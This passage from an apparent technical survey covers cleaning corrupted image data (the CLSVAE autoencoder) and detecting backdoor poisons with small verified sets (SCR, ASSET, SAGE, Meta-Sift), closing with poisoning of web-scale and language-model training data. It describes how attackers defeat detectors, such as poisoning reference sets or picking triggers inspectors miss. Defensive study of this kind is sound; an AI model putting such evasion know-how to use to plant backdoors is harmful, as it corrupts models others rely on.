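The method also removes examples from clean data, and it works poorly when anomalies are common because it relies on their being rare in the space of learning patterns. A widespread watermark would violate this assumption. The anomalies in these tests were naturally different examples, such as attack traffic, rather than normal examples that shared a defect.

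Stopping early doesn't identify which of the network's learned patterns are errors. Someone who recognises a watermark can supply this information by marking a few examples. Eduardo and colleagues took this approach in 2022, after a heavily regularised autoencoder without labels had repaired systematic errors poorly.

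## An autoencoder guided by a few labelled examples

Eduardo and colleagues proposed the Clean Subspace Variational Autoencoder (CLSVAE). The user labels a few examples as clean or corrupted but doesn't have to repair any by hand. The method assumes that most of the data is clean. It gives every example a suspicion score and repairs the ones it flags.

### Why clean images should need a shorter code

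Eduardo and colleagues propose a compression hypothesis, that an autoencoder needs a smaller code for clean data than for corrupted data. The code for a photo with a black square across it, for example, has to record both the photo and the square. If they are right, one can reserve part of the code for errors, and rebuilding an image without that part should give the clean version.

They tested this on Frey-Faces, a set of 1,965 small grey pictures of one person's face. They trained ordinary variational autoencoders, with codes of 2 to 50 numbers, on the clean pictures and on a version in which 35% of the pictures had a square. They estimated the entropy of each version, roughly the average message length needed to describe a picture. The corrupted version had the higher entropy at every code length. As the code grew from 2 to 10 numbers, the entropy of the clean version also fell faster,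 so short codes were more useful for clean pictures.

The test uses one dataset and one kind of error, and it compares a clean dataset with a mixed one rather than clean pictures with damaged ones. Some errors make a picture simpler. An all-black frame from a broken camera, for example, contains almost nothing to record. Eduardo (2022), in *Data Cleaning with Variational Autoencoders*, limits the idea to examples that combine clean content with an error, which excludes pictures that don't belong in the dataset.

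### A code in two parts

CLSVAE splits the code into a clean part z_c and an error part z_d, which had ten and five numbers in the experiments. Each part has its own encoder, and a single decoder rebuilds the image from both. Let y be 1 if an image is clean and 0 if it is corrupted, whatever its class label ("shirt" or "shoe") may be. The decoder receives the list

[z_c; y · z_ε + (1 − y) · z_d],

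where the semicolon joins the two parts and z_ε is random noise centred on zero. The decoder therefore gets the error code of a corrupted image, but only noise in its place for a clean one. Written as a mixture of two cases, the model is

p(x | z_c, z_d, z_ε, y) = p(x | [z_c; z_ε])ʸ · p(x | [z_c; z_d])¹⁻ʸ.

Only the first factor remains when y = 1, and only the second when y = 0.

Noise contains no information about the image, so everything about a clean image has to pass through z_c. The decoder also learns to draw no error when the second part is close to zero. Training with exact zeros instead of noise worked less well. Eduardo suspects that the noise creates a margin that keeps the codes of real errors away from zero.

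The prior for the error part is also much wider, with a spread of 5 compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for the clean part, so error codes can lie far from zero with little penalty. These spreads matter in practice, although in theory the networks could rescale their numbers to compensate. The random steps of training probably make such rescaling unlikely.

A small classifier reads both parts of the code, z_c for clean content and z_d for errors, and outputs π, the probability that the image is clean. Using z_d alone gave worse results. Because the classifier also reads z_c, z_d doesn't need to contain information about the clean content. Training the classifier could push information about errors into z_c, so Eduardo blocked the classifier's training signal from changing the clean encoder.

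Other models split their codes in similar ways. *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (Klys, Snell and Zemel) reserves part of the code for features associated with a yes-or-no label. *Contrastive Variational Autoencoder Enhances Salient Features* (Abid and Zou, 2019) separates what two datasets share from what is prominent in only one of them. The most similar model is the later *SepVAE* (Louiset, Duchesnay and colleagues, 2023), which separates signs of disease from normal variation in medical images. Like CLSVAE, it has two encoders, one decoder, a classifier and a penalty on shared information, and it gives the decoder zeros in place of the disease code for healthy people. But SepVAE needs a group label for every image, whereas CLSVAE has to infer nearly all of its labels.

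### The training loss

The loss has three terms and a penalty. For an unlabelled image, training maximises

L(x) = E[π log p(x | [z_c; z_ε]) + (1 − π) log p(x | [z_c; z_d]) − KL(π ‖ α)] − KL(z_c) − KL(z_d).

E is the average over the codes and the noise. KL(π ‖ α) keeps π near α, a prior guess at the clean share of the data, and the last two terms keep the codes near their priors. Eduardo and colleagues' earlier model for tables used a similar weighting, but it assigned suspicious values to a deliberately vague model of errors. Here, suspicious images go to a decoder that can learn to draw the error, so training puts less pressure on the clean part to learn it.

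This term lets the model learn from the whole dataset. With only the labelled images, it would have a few dozen to a few hundred examples and would easily overfit.

For a labelled image, L(x, y) uses the known y in place of π. This trains the model to leave out the error code when rebuilding images labelled clean and to use it when rebuilding images labelled corrupted. Without any labels, the model could use z_d to encode some other difference between images, such as whether they show shoes or shirts.

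L(x, y) no longer contains π, so it doesn't train the classifier. That requires a third term, the weighted cross-entropy

C(x, y) = −E[y log π + ω(1 − y) log(1 − π)].

This loss penalises the classifier for giving a low probability to the correct answer. The weight ω is the ratio of images marked clean to images marked corrupted, with a minimum of 1. The weight prevents the classifier from achieving a low loss by calling nearly everything clean.

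With N training images, of which m have labels, the full loss to minimise is

−(1/N) · [sum of L(x) + sum of L(x, y)] + (β/m) · [sum of C(x, y)] + λ · dCorr(z_c, z_d).

β is large so that the few labels aren't outweighed by the other terms. With 54,000 training images, 180 labels and β = 100, each labelled image has 30,000 times as much weight in the third term as an image has in the first two.

The last item is the distance-correlation penalty, which discourages the two parts of the code from containing the same information. If z_c kept a trace of the black square, the square would reappear in the repaired image. If z_d contained part of the shirt, the repair would lose it. To compute the penalty on a batch of images, take the distance a_kl between the clean codes of every pair of images k and l, and centre it:

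A_kl = a_kl − (average of row k) − (average of column l) + (average of all entries).

The same steps on the error codes give B_kl. Then

dCorr = (sum of A_kl · B_kl) / √((sum of A_kl²) · (sum of B_kl²)).

The result is close to 0 if the codes are independent and close to 1 if images with similar clean codes also have similar error codes. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also detects nonlinear relationships. The factor λ starts at 0 and rises during training to 100 or 1,000.

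The penalty assumes that an error is equally likely to affect any kind of image. The source tag on PASCAL VOC's horse pictures may well violate this assumption. If an error is associated with one class, the two parts of the code should be independent only within each class. Eduardo leaves such errors to future work.

### One damaged image from start to finish

Suppose that the training set contains a striped shirt with a black square over the chest, and that nobody has labelled this image. After training, CLSVAE processes it as follows:

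1. The clean encoder turns the image into ten numbers that describe the shirt. The error encoder turns it into five numbers, which lie far from zero in a region that the model uses for this square.
2. The classifier reads all 15 numbers and outputs, say, π = 0.02.
3. The suspicion score is A(x) = −ln π, or 3.9. The suggested threshold is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, which corresponds to a 50% chance of being clean, so the method flags the image.
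4. The decoder receives the ten clean numbers and five zeros, and draws a shirt without the square.

The pixels under the square are gone, so the decoder fills them in with what similar shirts usually have there. The stripes may come back, but a small logo under the square won't. The decoder also redraws the whole picture, so if the image has 784 pixels and the square covers 36, the other 748 undamaged pixels can change slightly. Eduardo suggests finding the damaged pixels first and replacing only those.

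### Experiments on three image sets

Eduardo and colleagues added errors to three sets of small images. The errors were one-pixel-wide lines across the whole image and 6 × 6 pixel squares. Each line or square always covered the same pixels.

| Image set | Images | Clean classes | Types of error | Labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Shapes | 5,000 white shapes on black | 4 | 4 lines | 40 to 400 |
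| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 grey pictures of clothing | 10 | 4 lines, 4 squares | 90 to 900 |
| Frey-Faces | 1,965 grey pictures of a face | 1 | 4 squares | 25 to 250 |

They corrupted 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% of the images, and labelled 5, 10, 25 or 50 images for each clean class and each type of error. They repeated every setting with five random versions of the data. They kept α, the prior guess of the clean share, at 0.6 throughout, although the true share ranged from 55% to 85%.

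The paper compares CLSVAE with four other variational autoencoders. VAE-L2 uses no labels and relies on a strong penalty on its weights. VAEGMM is designed for classification with very few labels. CVAE is given a label for every training image showing whether it is corrupted. CCVAE uses the same few labels as CLSVAE but reserves a single number in its code to represent whether an image is corrupted. To repair an image, CCVAE sets this number to the typical value for clean images.

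The next table shows average precision for detection (chance is about 0.35) and the error of the repaired pixels (lower is better). In this setting, 35% of the images were corrupt and each class had ten labels. On Fashion-MNIST, that is 180 labels, or 0.25% of the 70,000 images.

| Model | Detection, shapes | Detection, clothing | Detection, faces | Repair error, shapes | Repair error, clothing | Repair error, faces |
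|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-L2 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.049 | 1.362 | 10.32 |
| VAEGMM | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.974 | 3.161 | 22.32 |
| CVAE | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.429 | 1.732 | 3.190 |
| CCVAE | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.031 | 1.719 | 0.947 |
| CLSVAE without the penalty | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.018 | 0.854 | 0.269 |
| CLSVAE | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.572 | 0.321 |

The repair error is a standardised squared error over the pixels that the line or square covered. If standardising means dividing by the pixels' natural variance, as it usually does, filling in the average value would score about 1 on clothing and faces. By that measure, only CLSVAE made useful repairs on clothing.

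CCVAE detected errors about as well as CLSVAE on all three sets, so the two-part code isn't necessary for good detection. It does help with repair. CCVAE sometimes left the line or square in place, and more often removed it but drew the wrong clothing underneath.

On Synthetic-Shapes, the unlabelled VAE-L2 reached 0.93, so labels were barely needed to find the errors. Eduardo and colleagues put this down to the dataset being easy. A heavily restricted network can represent four plain shapes, and presumably has little capacity left for the lines. On clothing, the same approach scored only 0.49 and blurred the pictures, which is the regularisation dilemma from the previous section.

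CVAE scored about the same as chance on clothing images, even though it had a label for every training image. It rebuilds each image as if the image were clean and scores it by how bad the reconstruction is. This fails if the network can still reproduce the error. Eduardo and colleagues also suggest that a single yes-or-no variable can't describe eight kinds of error.

The paper's headline result is that CLSVAE's repair error on clothing was 58% lower than that of VAE-L2, the closest competing method. This is less certain than it sounds, because the gap was 0.79 and VAE-L2's standard error was 1.14 (CLSVAE's was 0.24). The evidence is stronger on faces, where CLSVAE's error was about a third of CCVAE's and the gap was around three standard errors.

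The distance-correlation penalty also had mixed effects. It raised detection on faces from 0.85 to 0.99 and improved repairs on clothing, but made repairs on faces slightly worse. Eduardo and colleagues value it mainly for making results more consistent between runs.

Repairing an image also changes its undamaged pixels. On clothing images, the error on these pixels was 0.108 for CLSVAE, compared with 0.136 for CCVAE and 0.175 for VAE-L2. VAEGMM had the lowest error, 0.095, but it largely reproduced its input, including the damage.

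More labels improved both detection and repair for CLSVAE and CCVAE, and CLSVAE's lead in repair grew as more of the data was corrupted. However, Eduardo and colleagues chose each model's settings using 25 labels per class. A user with only five or ten would have fewer labels for choosing settings, so the results for very small labelled sets are somewhat optimistic. Training CLSVAE on Fashion-MNIST took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 35 for VAE-L2 and 50 for CCVAE.

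### Errors that nobody has labelled

The labels in these experiments covered every type of error. Eduardo describes this as an advantage, because the user decides what to remove and the model leaves other unusual images alone. But the method may therefore miss any error that the user hasn't noticed. If no label marks a watermark as an error, the model may encode it in the clean part of the code like any other feature.

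Finding examples to label can also take much longer than labelling them. With 35% of Fashion-MNIST corrupt and eight types of error, each type affects about 4.4% of the images, so a user has to look through about 230 images to find ten of one type. For an error that affects 0.1% of the images, this rises to 10,000.

*Generalizable Data Cleaning of Tabular Data in Latent Space* (Reis, Abdelaal and Binnig, 2024) introduces Lopster, a method that does not need examples of each error. Lopster takes a sample of mostly clean table rows and damages them, for instance by deleting a value or tripling a price. It learns to represent each kind of damage as a certain number of steps in one direction of the code, and it repairs a value by stepping back. A price that is 2.6 times too high can get the same correction as one that is three times too high, even if the training data contained no 2.6-fold errors.

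On a public benchmark with errors that weren't used in training, Lopster did better than existing methods on categorical columns and about as well on numeric columns. But its clean sample was around 15% of the table, far more than the labels CLSVAE needs. Lopster also trains a separate model for each column.

### Larger images, harder errors and attackers

CLSVAE's tests used grey or black-and-white images of at most 28 × 28 pixels, and all the errors were artificial. Eduardo explains that public datasets rarely include both real errors and the undamaged originals, which are needed to measure repairs. The tests didn't include text watermarks, blurred patches or tables. The method may fail when an error distorts the whole image, because the decoder needs some intact pixels to reconstruct the rest.

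Eduardo suggested using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, together with a classifier trained on the few labelled examples. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (Daras, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) later combined these two parts to train a good image generator on partly bad data, rather than to repair individual images. Its classifier learns to tell noised clean images from noised corrupted ones. The generator learns from the corrupted images only at noise levels where the classifier can hardly tell the two apart, because at those levels the corrupted images are safe to use.

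The method scales to full-size colour photos and doesn't require a description of the damage. It works well for blur, because noise quickly hides the fine detail that blur removes. Masked images need much more noise before they become usable, and the same probably applies to black squares. In the extreme case, using the method is equivalent to throwing the corrupted images away.

None of CLSVAE's tests involved an attacker. The lines and squares were easy to see, and the labelled examples included each of them, whereas an attacker can choose a trigger that the person labelling the data is unlikely to notice. CLSVAE also ignores class labels, so it can't use a mismatch such as a picture of a truck labelled "deer". Eduardo suggests giving the class label to the decoder as well, since class labels can also contain systematic errors, but hasn't tested this.

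## What a small verified set adds to backdoor detection

In the last section, an autoencoder learned from labelled examples which visible errors to remove. When an attacker may have poisoned the data, verified examples can also settle questions that can't be settled with any amount of suspect data.

### Choosing from a short list

Robust estimation normally requires most of the data to be good. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied what is possible without a good majority. If half of the data is real and the other half has the same shape but a different centre, no algorithm can guarantee that it will pick the right mean, but an algorithm can return both means. A list-decodable learning algorithm returns at most m answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate.

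Suppose we have 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, and 20% of them are real. The real points follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The attacker arranges the other 8,000 points into four groups of 2,000, each with the same shape as the real data, with all five centres 10 units apart. Any of the five groups could be the real one, so the algorithm returns five means. More groups wouldn't help the attacker, because a group of fewer than 2,000 points is too small to pass for the real data.

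One verified example is now enough to choose the right mean. It is closer to a particular wrong mean only if it lies more than five standard deviations in that direction, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. Used alone, it would be a poor estimate of that mean, since a typical point lies √1,000 ≈ 32 units from its group's centre. The group's average is off by only about √(1,000/2,000) ≈ 0.7 units.

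For the general result, let α be the real share of the data, and suppose the real data has variance at most σ² in every direction. With at least d/α points in d dimensions, Charikar and colleagues can return a list of order 1/α means, one of which is within order

σ√(log(2/α)/α)

of the truth. For α = 20%, this is 3.4σ times a constant, in any number of dimensions. If at least 51% of the data is real, a list of one is enough.

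"Learning from Untrusted Data" uses the term semi-verified learning for learning from untrusted data plus a small verified set. About log(m) verified examples are enough to choose among m candidate answers, because each one reduces the chance of preferring a given wrong answer by a roughly constant factor. If a task needs only three verified examples, an algorithm that has none can try random triples from the untrusted data instead. When 20% of the data is good, one triple in 125 is entirely good, so 400 tries have a 96% chance of including at least one.

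The verified examples can't improve the answers on the list, though. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, so the answer chosen from them was inaccurate too. These guarantees also concern averages over clean data, so, as with SEVER, they don't rule out a backdoor.

Poisoned examples are usually a small minority of a whole dataset, but they can make up half of a single class. The tests below include such a case.

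### SCR

Clean references can show a detector how much normal examples vary and where to set its threshold. Yang and colleagues' method, Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (SCR), uses them for both:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data, and record the representation h of every training image and every reference image.
2. Rebuild each training image's h as a weighted average of the reference representations from the same class. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. SCR chooses them separately for each image to make the average as close to h as possible, with a small penalty on large weights.
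3. Subtract this average from h. What remains is the residual r.
4. Look for a shift that many residuals in a class share. SCR models them as a mixture of two bell curves, (1 − π)N(0, I) + πN(u, I), and estimates the shift u and the share π of shifted images.
5. Compare the size of u between classes. A class is suspicious if its shift exceeds the median by more than ten times the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the classes normally differ.
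6. In each suspicious class, score every image by how far its residual extends in the direction of u, and flag the high scores.

Suppose a network represents deer in forests near (0, 0) and deer in snow near (4, 0), and the trigger adds 3 to the second number. For a poisoned image at (3, 3), the closest mix of the two is one quarter forest and three quarters snow, or (3, 0). Subtracting that mix leaves (0, 3), which is the trigger's effect. Subtracting the class average of (2, 0) would leave (1, 3), which still contains some of the difference between forest and snow.

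SCR looks for a shift that many images share, because a large residual alone isn't suspicious. Thirty reference images can't cover every kind of deer, so a clean image can have a large residual too. When Yang and colleagues scored images by the size of the residual instead of its direction, the share of poisons found fell from 99.7% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.9% to 16% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

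The references also set the threshold for the scores in step 6. SCR rebuilds each reference image from the other references of its class, since otherwise it could rebuild the image perfectly from itself. If the n reference scores have mean m and standard deviation s, the threshold is

m + t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where t comes from Student's t distribution and aims for a false positive rate of 1%. With 30 references, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With three, it is 8.0, because three scores say little about how much clean images vary, and many poisons may then fall below it.

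### Comparison with eight other detectors

Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of them on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where the other three didn't work well enough to be worth detecting. The table shows the average percentages of poisoned and of clean images that each method flagged.

| Method | What it examines | CIFAR-10, poisoned / clean | CIFAR-100, poisoned / clean | Tiny ImageNet, poisoned / clean |
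|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | How predictions change when parts of the network are switched off | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% |
| SCAn | Variation that all classes should share | 40.0% / 0% | 65.9% / 0% | 65.7% / 0% |
| Beatrix | How values in the network vary together | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% |
| SAM-Beatrix | The same, after training that strengthens the backdoor's effect | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% |
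| AGPD | Gradients of the network's activations | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% |
| FLARE | Unusual values in all layers | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% |
| SPECTRE | Rescaled representations | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
| Confusion Training | What a network can still learn despite contradictory labels | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |
| SCR | Residuals from clean references | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |

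SCR found at least 98% of the poisons in every test. Each of the other methods found fewer than 80% in at least one test on every dataset. Against COMBAT, an attack that poisoned half of its target class, SCR found nearly all the poisons, while SPECTRE found 38% even though it was given the target class and the number of poisons. AGPD had clean references, like SCR, but found none of the poisons, so clean references don't guarantee success here.

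The comparison doesn't show every method at its best. FLARE's own tests poisoned 10% of the dataset, compared with 5% or less here. Confusion Training received only 300 reference images on CIFAR-10, although *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) says Confusion Training needs at least 2,000.

When SCR used the nearest reference image alone instead of a weighted average of its references, it found only 18% of the poisons on CIFAR-10 and none on the other two datasets. The nearest reference presumably differs from the image in many ways unrelated to the trigger, and these differences hide the shared shift.

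Class screening (step 5) matters just as much for limiting false positives. Without it, SCR found the same share of poisons but flagged 47% of the clean images on CIFAR-10, 56% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on Tiny ImageNet, even though the threshold is set for 1%. SCR always finds a direction in which a class's training images are shifted, even if the class is clean. The training images then score higher along that direction than the reference images, which weren't used to choose it. Screening can't prevent this in the attacked class, which may be why that class can lose more than a quarter of its clean images.

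Screening assumes that the attacker has a single target class. If the attacker relabels every image as the next class in the list, all the classes may contain a similar shift. None would then stand out from the median, so SCR would keep every image.

The number of references that somebody has to check also grows with the number of classes. Thirty per class means 300 images for CIFAR-10, or 0.6% of the training set, but 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which is 6% of each. Yang and colleagues tried between 3 and 50 per class and found that the share of poisons detected improved little beyond about 30.

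### Confusion Training and ASSET

SCR compares representations without changing the network. Two other methods use the clean references to train a network that treats poisoned and clean images differently.

Confusion Training gives the small verified set random labels and trains a network on it together with the suspect data. The random labels make it hard for the network to learn normal associations, such as that antlers mean "deer". But the verified images don't contain the trigger, so the network can still learn an attacker's rule that the trigger means "deer". Training images whose given labels the network still predicts are therefore suspicious.

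Confusion Training fails if the trigger resembles the target class's natural features, because the random labels then disrupt the backdoor too. Pan and colleagues found that it detected at least 95% of the poisons in six CIFAR-10 attacks but none of the 25 in the Narcissus attack. It also missed all 25,000 poisons in each of two standard attacks when half of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. They suggest that its settings were tuned for low poisoning rates.

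Their own method, ASSET, pushes the network in opposite directions on the two sets. Its references don't need class labels. The version for unlabelled training data works as follows:

1. Take a batch of reference images, and adjust the network so that its scores for the different classes become more equal.
2. Take a batch of training images, pick out the most suspicious ones, and adjust the network so that its scores on these become less equal.
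3. Repeat both steps many times, then flag the training images with the most unequal scores.

Clean training images resemble the references, so the two adjustments roughly cancel for them. Poisoned images are affected mainly by the second. To pick out suspicious images in step 2, ASSET trains a much smaller network in a similar way on the outputs of a model that has learned the backdoor. Without this selection, clean images dominate every batch, and ASSET found only 39% of the poisons when a patch attack affected 5% of CIFAR-10, compared with 99.5% with it.

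Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET found 95.8% of the poisons on average and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean images. It found 23 of the 25 Narcissus poisons, while none of the seven other detectors found more than three. It also flagged about 170 clean images in that test, so only about one in eight flagged images was poisoned. For networks trained without class labels, it found over 91% of the poisons in each of three attacks. An attacker who knew every detail of the defence could reduce detection to 36% in the worst case, but this was much harder for an attacker who didn't know the network's design.

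ASSET needs very few reference images. With ten instead of 1,000, it still found 98.2% of the patch poisons. SCR needs more, probably because it uses them to reproduce the variation within each class, whereas ASSET uses them mostly to steer training in the right direction.

The references have to resemble the training data. Pan and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 references with images from other datasets. Detection stayed at 98.6% with CIFAR-100 and fell to 87% with STL-10, another set of photographs. When the references were traffic signs, ASSET flagged every clean image and none of the poisoned ones, because the clean training images were as different from the references, to the network, as poisoned images would be.

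### What confirmed poisons add

If all the verified examples are clean, a detector has to treat anything unusual as a possible sign of poison. Confirmed poisons show it which differences to look for, much as the labelled errors did for the Clean Subspace model. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses both kinds of example, but far too few to train a classifier on.

SAGE instead trains a network on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset that the attacker hasn't touched, to place images of the same class close together. It then keeps this network fixed and compares every suspect image x with the verified examples:

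score(x) = [sum of g(j) · exp(τ · sim(x, j)) over all j] / [sum of exp(τ · sim(x, j)) over all j].

Here g(j) is 1 if verified example j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two representations, which ranges from −1 to 1. The number τ controls how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5.

With 20 clean examples and two poisoned ones, an image that is equally similar to all 22 gets a score of 2/22, or 0.09. To reach 0.5, its similarity to the poisoned examples must exceed its similarity to the clean ones by about ln(10)/τ. This is 0.18 for τ = 13, one of the values Han and colleagues used in their tests.

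These 22 examples were enough to find over 480 of 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, although up to about half of the removed images were clean. The tests used triggerless attacks, which try to get one particular test image misclassified. Deep k-NN, which needs no verified examples and flags images whose label differs from that of most of their neighbours, found between 19 and 219 of the 500 poisons.

SAGE did worse against backdoors. The next table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the target class poisoned, for Narcissus and three versions of an attack that selects which images to poison.

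| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Selected images, patch | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 81% | 7% |
| Selected images, blended pattern | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 57% | 10% |
| Selected images, wave pattern | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 76% | 7% |

FLARE's low attack success rates are misleading, because accuracy on normal images fell to between 46% and 55%. With SAGE, accuracy stayed at 93% to 95%, but the backdoor still worked on 13% to 46% of triggered inputs, which is a serious problem. SAGE's network learned to group ordinary photographs by class, so it may respond only weakly to a small patch or a faint pattern, which could explain the weaker results.

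SAGE also assumes that the confirmed poisons resemble the others. Han and colleagues note that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this would weaken the attack somewhat, and they haven't tested this.

### Why balance matters

The 20 clean examples included two from each class. When Han and colleagues instead chose clean examples at random, regardless of class, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisons rather than two to find a similar share of the rest. It also removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with 180 to 220 for the balanced set. The exact numbers are uncertain, since a balanced set of 22 led to the removal of about 270 to 510 clean images in the main tests, but the random sets still led to the removal of many more clean images.

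If we draw 20 images at random from ten equally large classes, an average of 1.2 classes will have no images in the sample. Suppose frogs are missing from the clean examples and the two confirmed poisons are altered pictures of frogs. An ordinary frog is then more similar to the poisons than to anything marked clean, so SAGE removes it. Even a large verified set can have this problem if it leaves out a rare class.

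### How well people find poisons

All these methods assume that somebody can tell clean examples from poisoned ones. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *META-SIFT* with 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and used a different attack to poison 10% of each set. Each inspector examined one set, with three inspectors per set, and judged whether each image, shown with its label, was clean.

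| What the attack altered | Number of attacks | Share of poisons that inspectors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 1 | 8% |
| The image and the label | 10 | 11% |
| Only the image | 5 | over 86% |

Inspectors also marked 9% of the clean images as poisoned. For the clean-label attacks in the last row, they therefore did only slightly better than marking 10% of the images at random, which would miss 90% of the poisons. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people may do better with larger photographs, but the study didn't test this.

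At these error rates, a set that has passed inspection can still contain many poisons. In a clean-label test, about 86 of the 100 poisons pass, along with about 820 clean images. The "verified" set is then 9.5% poisoned, compared with 10% before inspection. If the attack also changes the labels, about 1.3% of the verified set is poisoned.

Finding confirmed poisons for SAGE could be even harder. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and an inspector recognises 14% of the poisons, they would need to check about 1,400 images on average to find two. They would also mark about 130 clean images as poisoned, so the two correct marks would be useless unless a more careful examination could pick them out. Han and colleagues suggest that the examples could come from such examinations, by forensic experts or in investigations of past incidents.

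### One poison in the reference set

Even one or two poisoned examples per thousand in a reference set can do considerable damage. Zeng and colleagues added poisoned examples to the reference sets of five defences, and Pan and colleagues did the same for ASSET.

| Defence | Measure | Clean reference set | Poisons added | Result with poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unnatural fine patterns | Share of poisons found | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.1% |
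| ASSET | Share of poisons found | 99.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 85.4% |
| ASSET | Share of poisons found | 99.5% | 10 in 1,000 | 9.2% |
| MNTD, which detects backdoored networks | Area under the curve | 0.999 | 10 in 1,000 | 0.63 |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors from networks | Attack success rate | 12.6% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, which does the same | Attack success rate | 18.8% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.7% |
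| MW-Net, which reduces the effect of wrong labels | Accuracy | 91.2% | 20 in 100 | 81.8% |

Zeng and colleagues write in their abstract that performance collapses when less than 1% of the reference set is poisoned. Only one of their five results, the one for I-BAU, used less than 1%. Neural Cleanse needed 3% to fail this badly, and MW-Net performed reasonably well with 20% of its reference examples mislabelled.

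Fixed triggers partly explain the sensitivity. If a reference image contains the trigger, ASSET trains the network to treat the trigger as normal, which affects every poisoned example that shares it. SCR could have a similar problem, because if it rebuilt a poisoned image from a reference with the same trigger, the residual would not contain the trigger. Han and colleagues say that a poisoned example marked as clean would mislead SAGE too, but they didn't measure the effect.

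Picking references at random without checking them is risky. If 10% of a class is poisoned, the chance that 30 random images from it are all clean is only 4%. With the two images per class that SAGE uses, the chance is 81%. A small set also takes less work to check carefully.

### Choosing a clean set automatically

Since inspectors are unreliable, Zeng and colleagues also developed Meta-Sift, which selects a clean subset from the poisoned data itself. A model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones, because their labels are wrong or their content is unusual. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split of the dataset D into a training part B and a remainder that maximises

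the sum of loss(θ(B); z) over all examples z outside B,

where θ(B) are the weights of a model trained on B. B must contain the same number of examples from each class and at least half of the dataset overall, which reflects the assumption that most of the data is clean.

Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1:

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass.
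2. Go through the data once more, alternately training the classifier on the weighted images and adjusting a small second network that turns an image's loss into its weight. The adjustment gives low weights to images with a high loss.
3. Repeat this with five different random starts.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur every image, compute its weight with each of the five pairs of networks, and average the results.
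5. Keep the images with the highest average weights in each class.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift took less than ten minutes to select 1,000 images, with no poisons among them in any of the twelve attack settings. It also selected no poisons on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Five existing outlier scores were much less reliable, and several sometimes did worse than random selection. One of them, like Anti-Backdoor Learning, treats a low loss early in training as a sign of poison. When the attack was random label errors, the images this score selected as clean contained 4.5 times as many poisons as a random selection, because mislabelled images have a high loss.

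Other defences worked about as well with Meta-Sift's images as with known clean ones. I-BAU, for instance, reduced the success rate of a patch attack on traffic signs from 97% to 11% with Meta-Sift's images and to 13% with known clean ones. With images chosen at random from the poisoned data, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

The selected set has to stay small. On traffic signs, Meta-Sift could select about 5% of the data before it began to include poisons from the hardest attacks. The images with the highest weights may also be especially typical of their class. Zeng and colleagues think this could help methods such as I-BAU, but it might hurt SCR, which needs references that also cover the unusual members of a class.

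Han and colleagues obtained much worse results when they used Meta-Sift as a detector. They removed the 1,000 lowest-ranked images from CIFAR-10 and caught between 24 and 105 of the 500 poisons, where random removal would catch ten. Triggerless attacks still succeeded in 15% to 60% of trials. On Tiny ImageNet, Meta-Sift caught about three of 250 poisons, hardly more than chance. But Meta-Sift is designed only to put clean images at the top of its ranking, which it can do even if most of the poisons are in the middle. The test therefore shows that Meta-Sift is a poor filter for triggerless attacks, but doesn't show whether its top 1,000 images were clean.

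A set chosen by Meta-Sift also can't fully replace a verified set. In the example with five equally plausible groups, the verified point helped because somebody knew from outside the data that it was real. Meta-Sift uses only the data and the assumption that most of each class is clean. If an attacker has poisoned half of a class, as in COMBAT, that assumption provides no basis for choosing the clean half.

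## Web-scale and language-model training data

Most of the detectors described so far worked with class labels, tens of thousands of examples and a network that trains in minutes. Web pages, captioned images and chatbot conversations are much harder to clean.

Web-scale and language-model training datasets usually have no classes, so a detector can't look for an odd minority within each one. Poisoned examples can also be a far smaller share of the data than in classification datasets. As few as 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, so even an accurate filter would mostly flag clean text.

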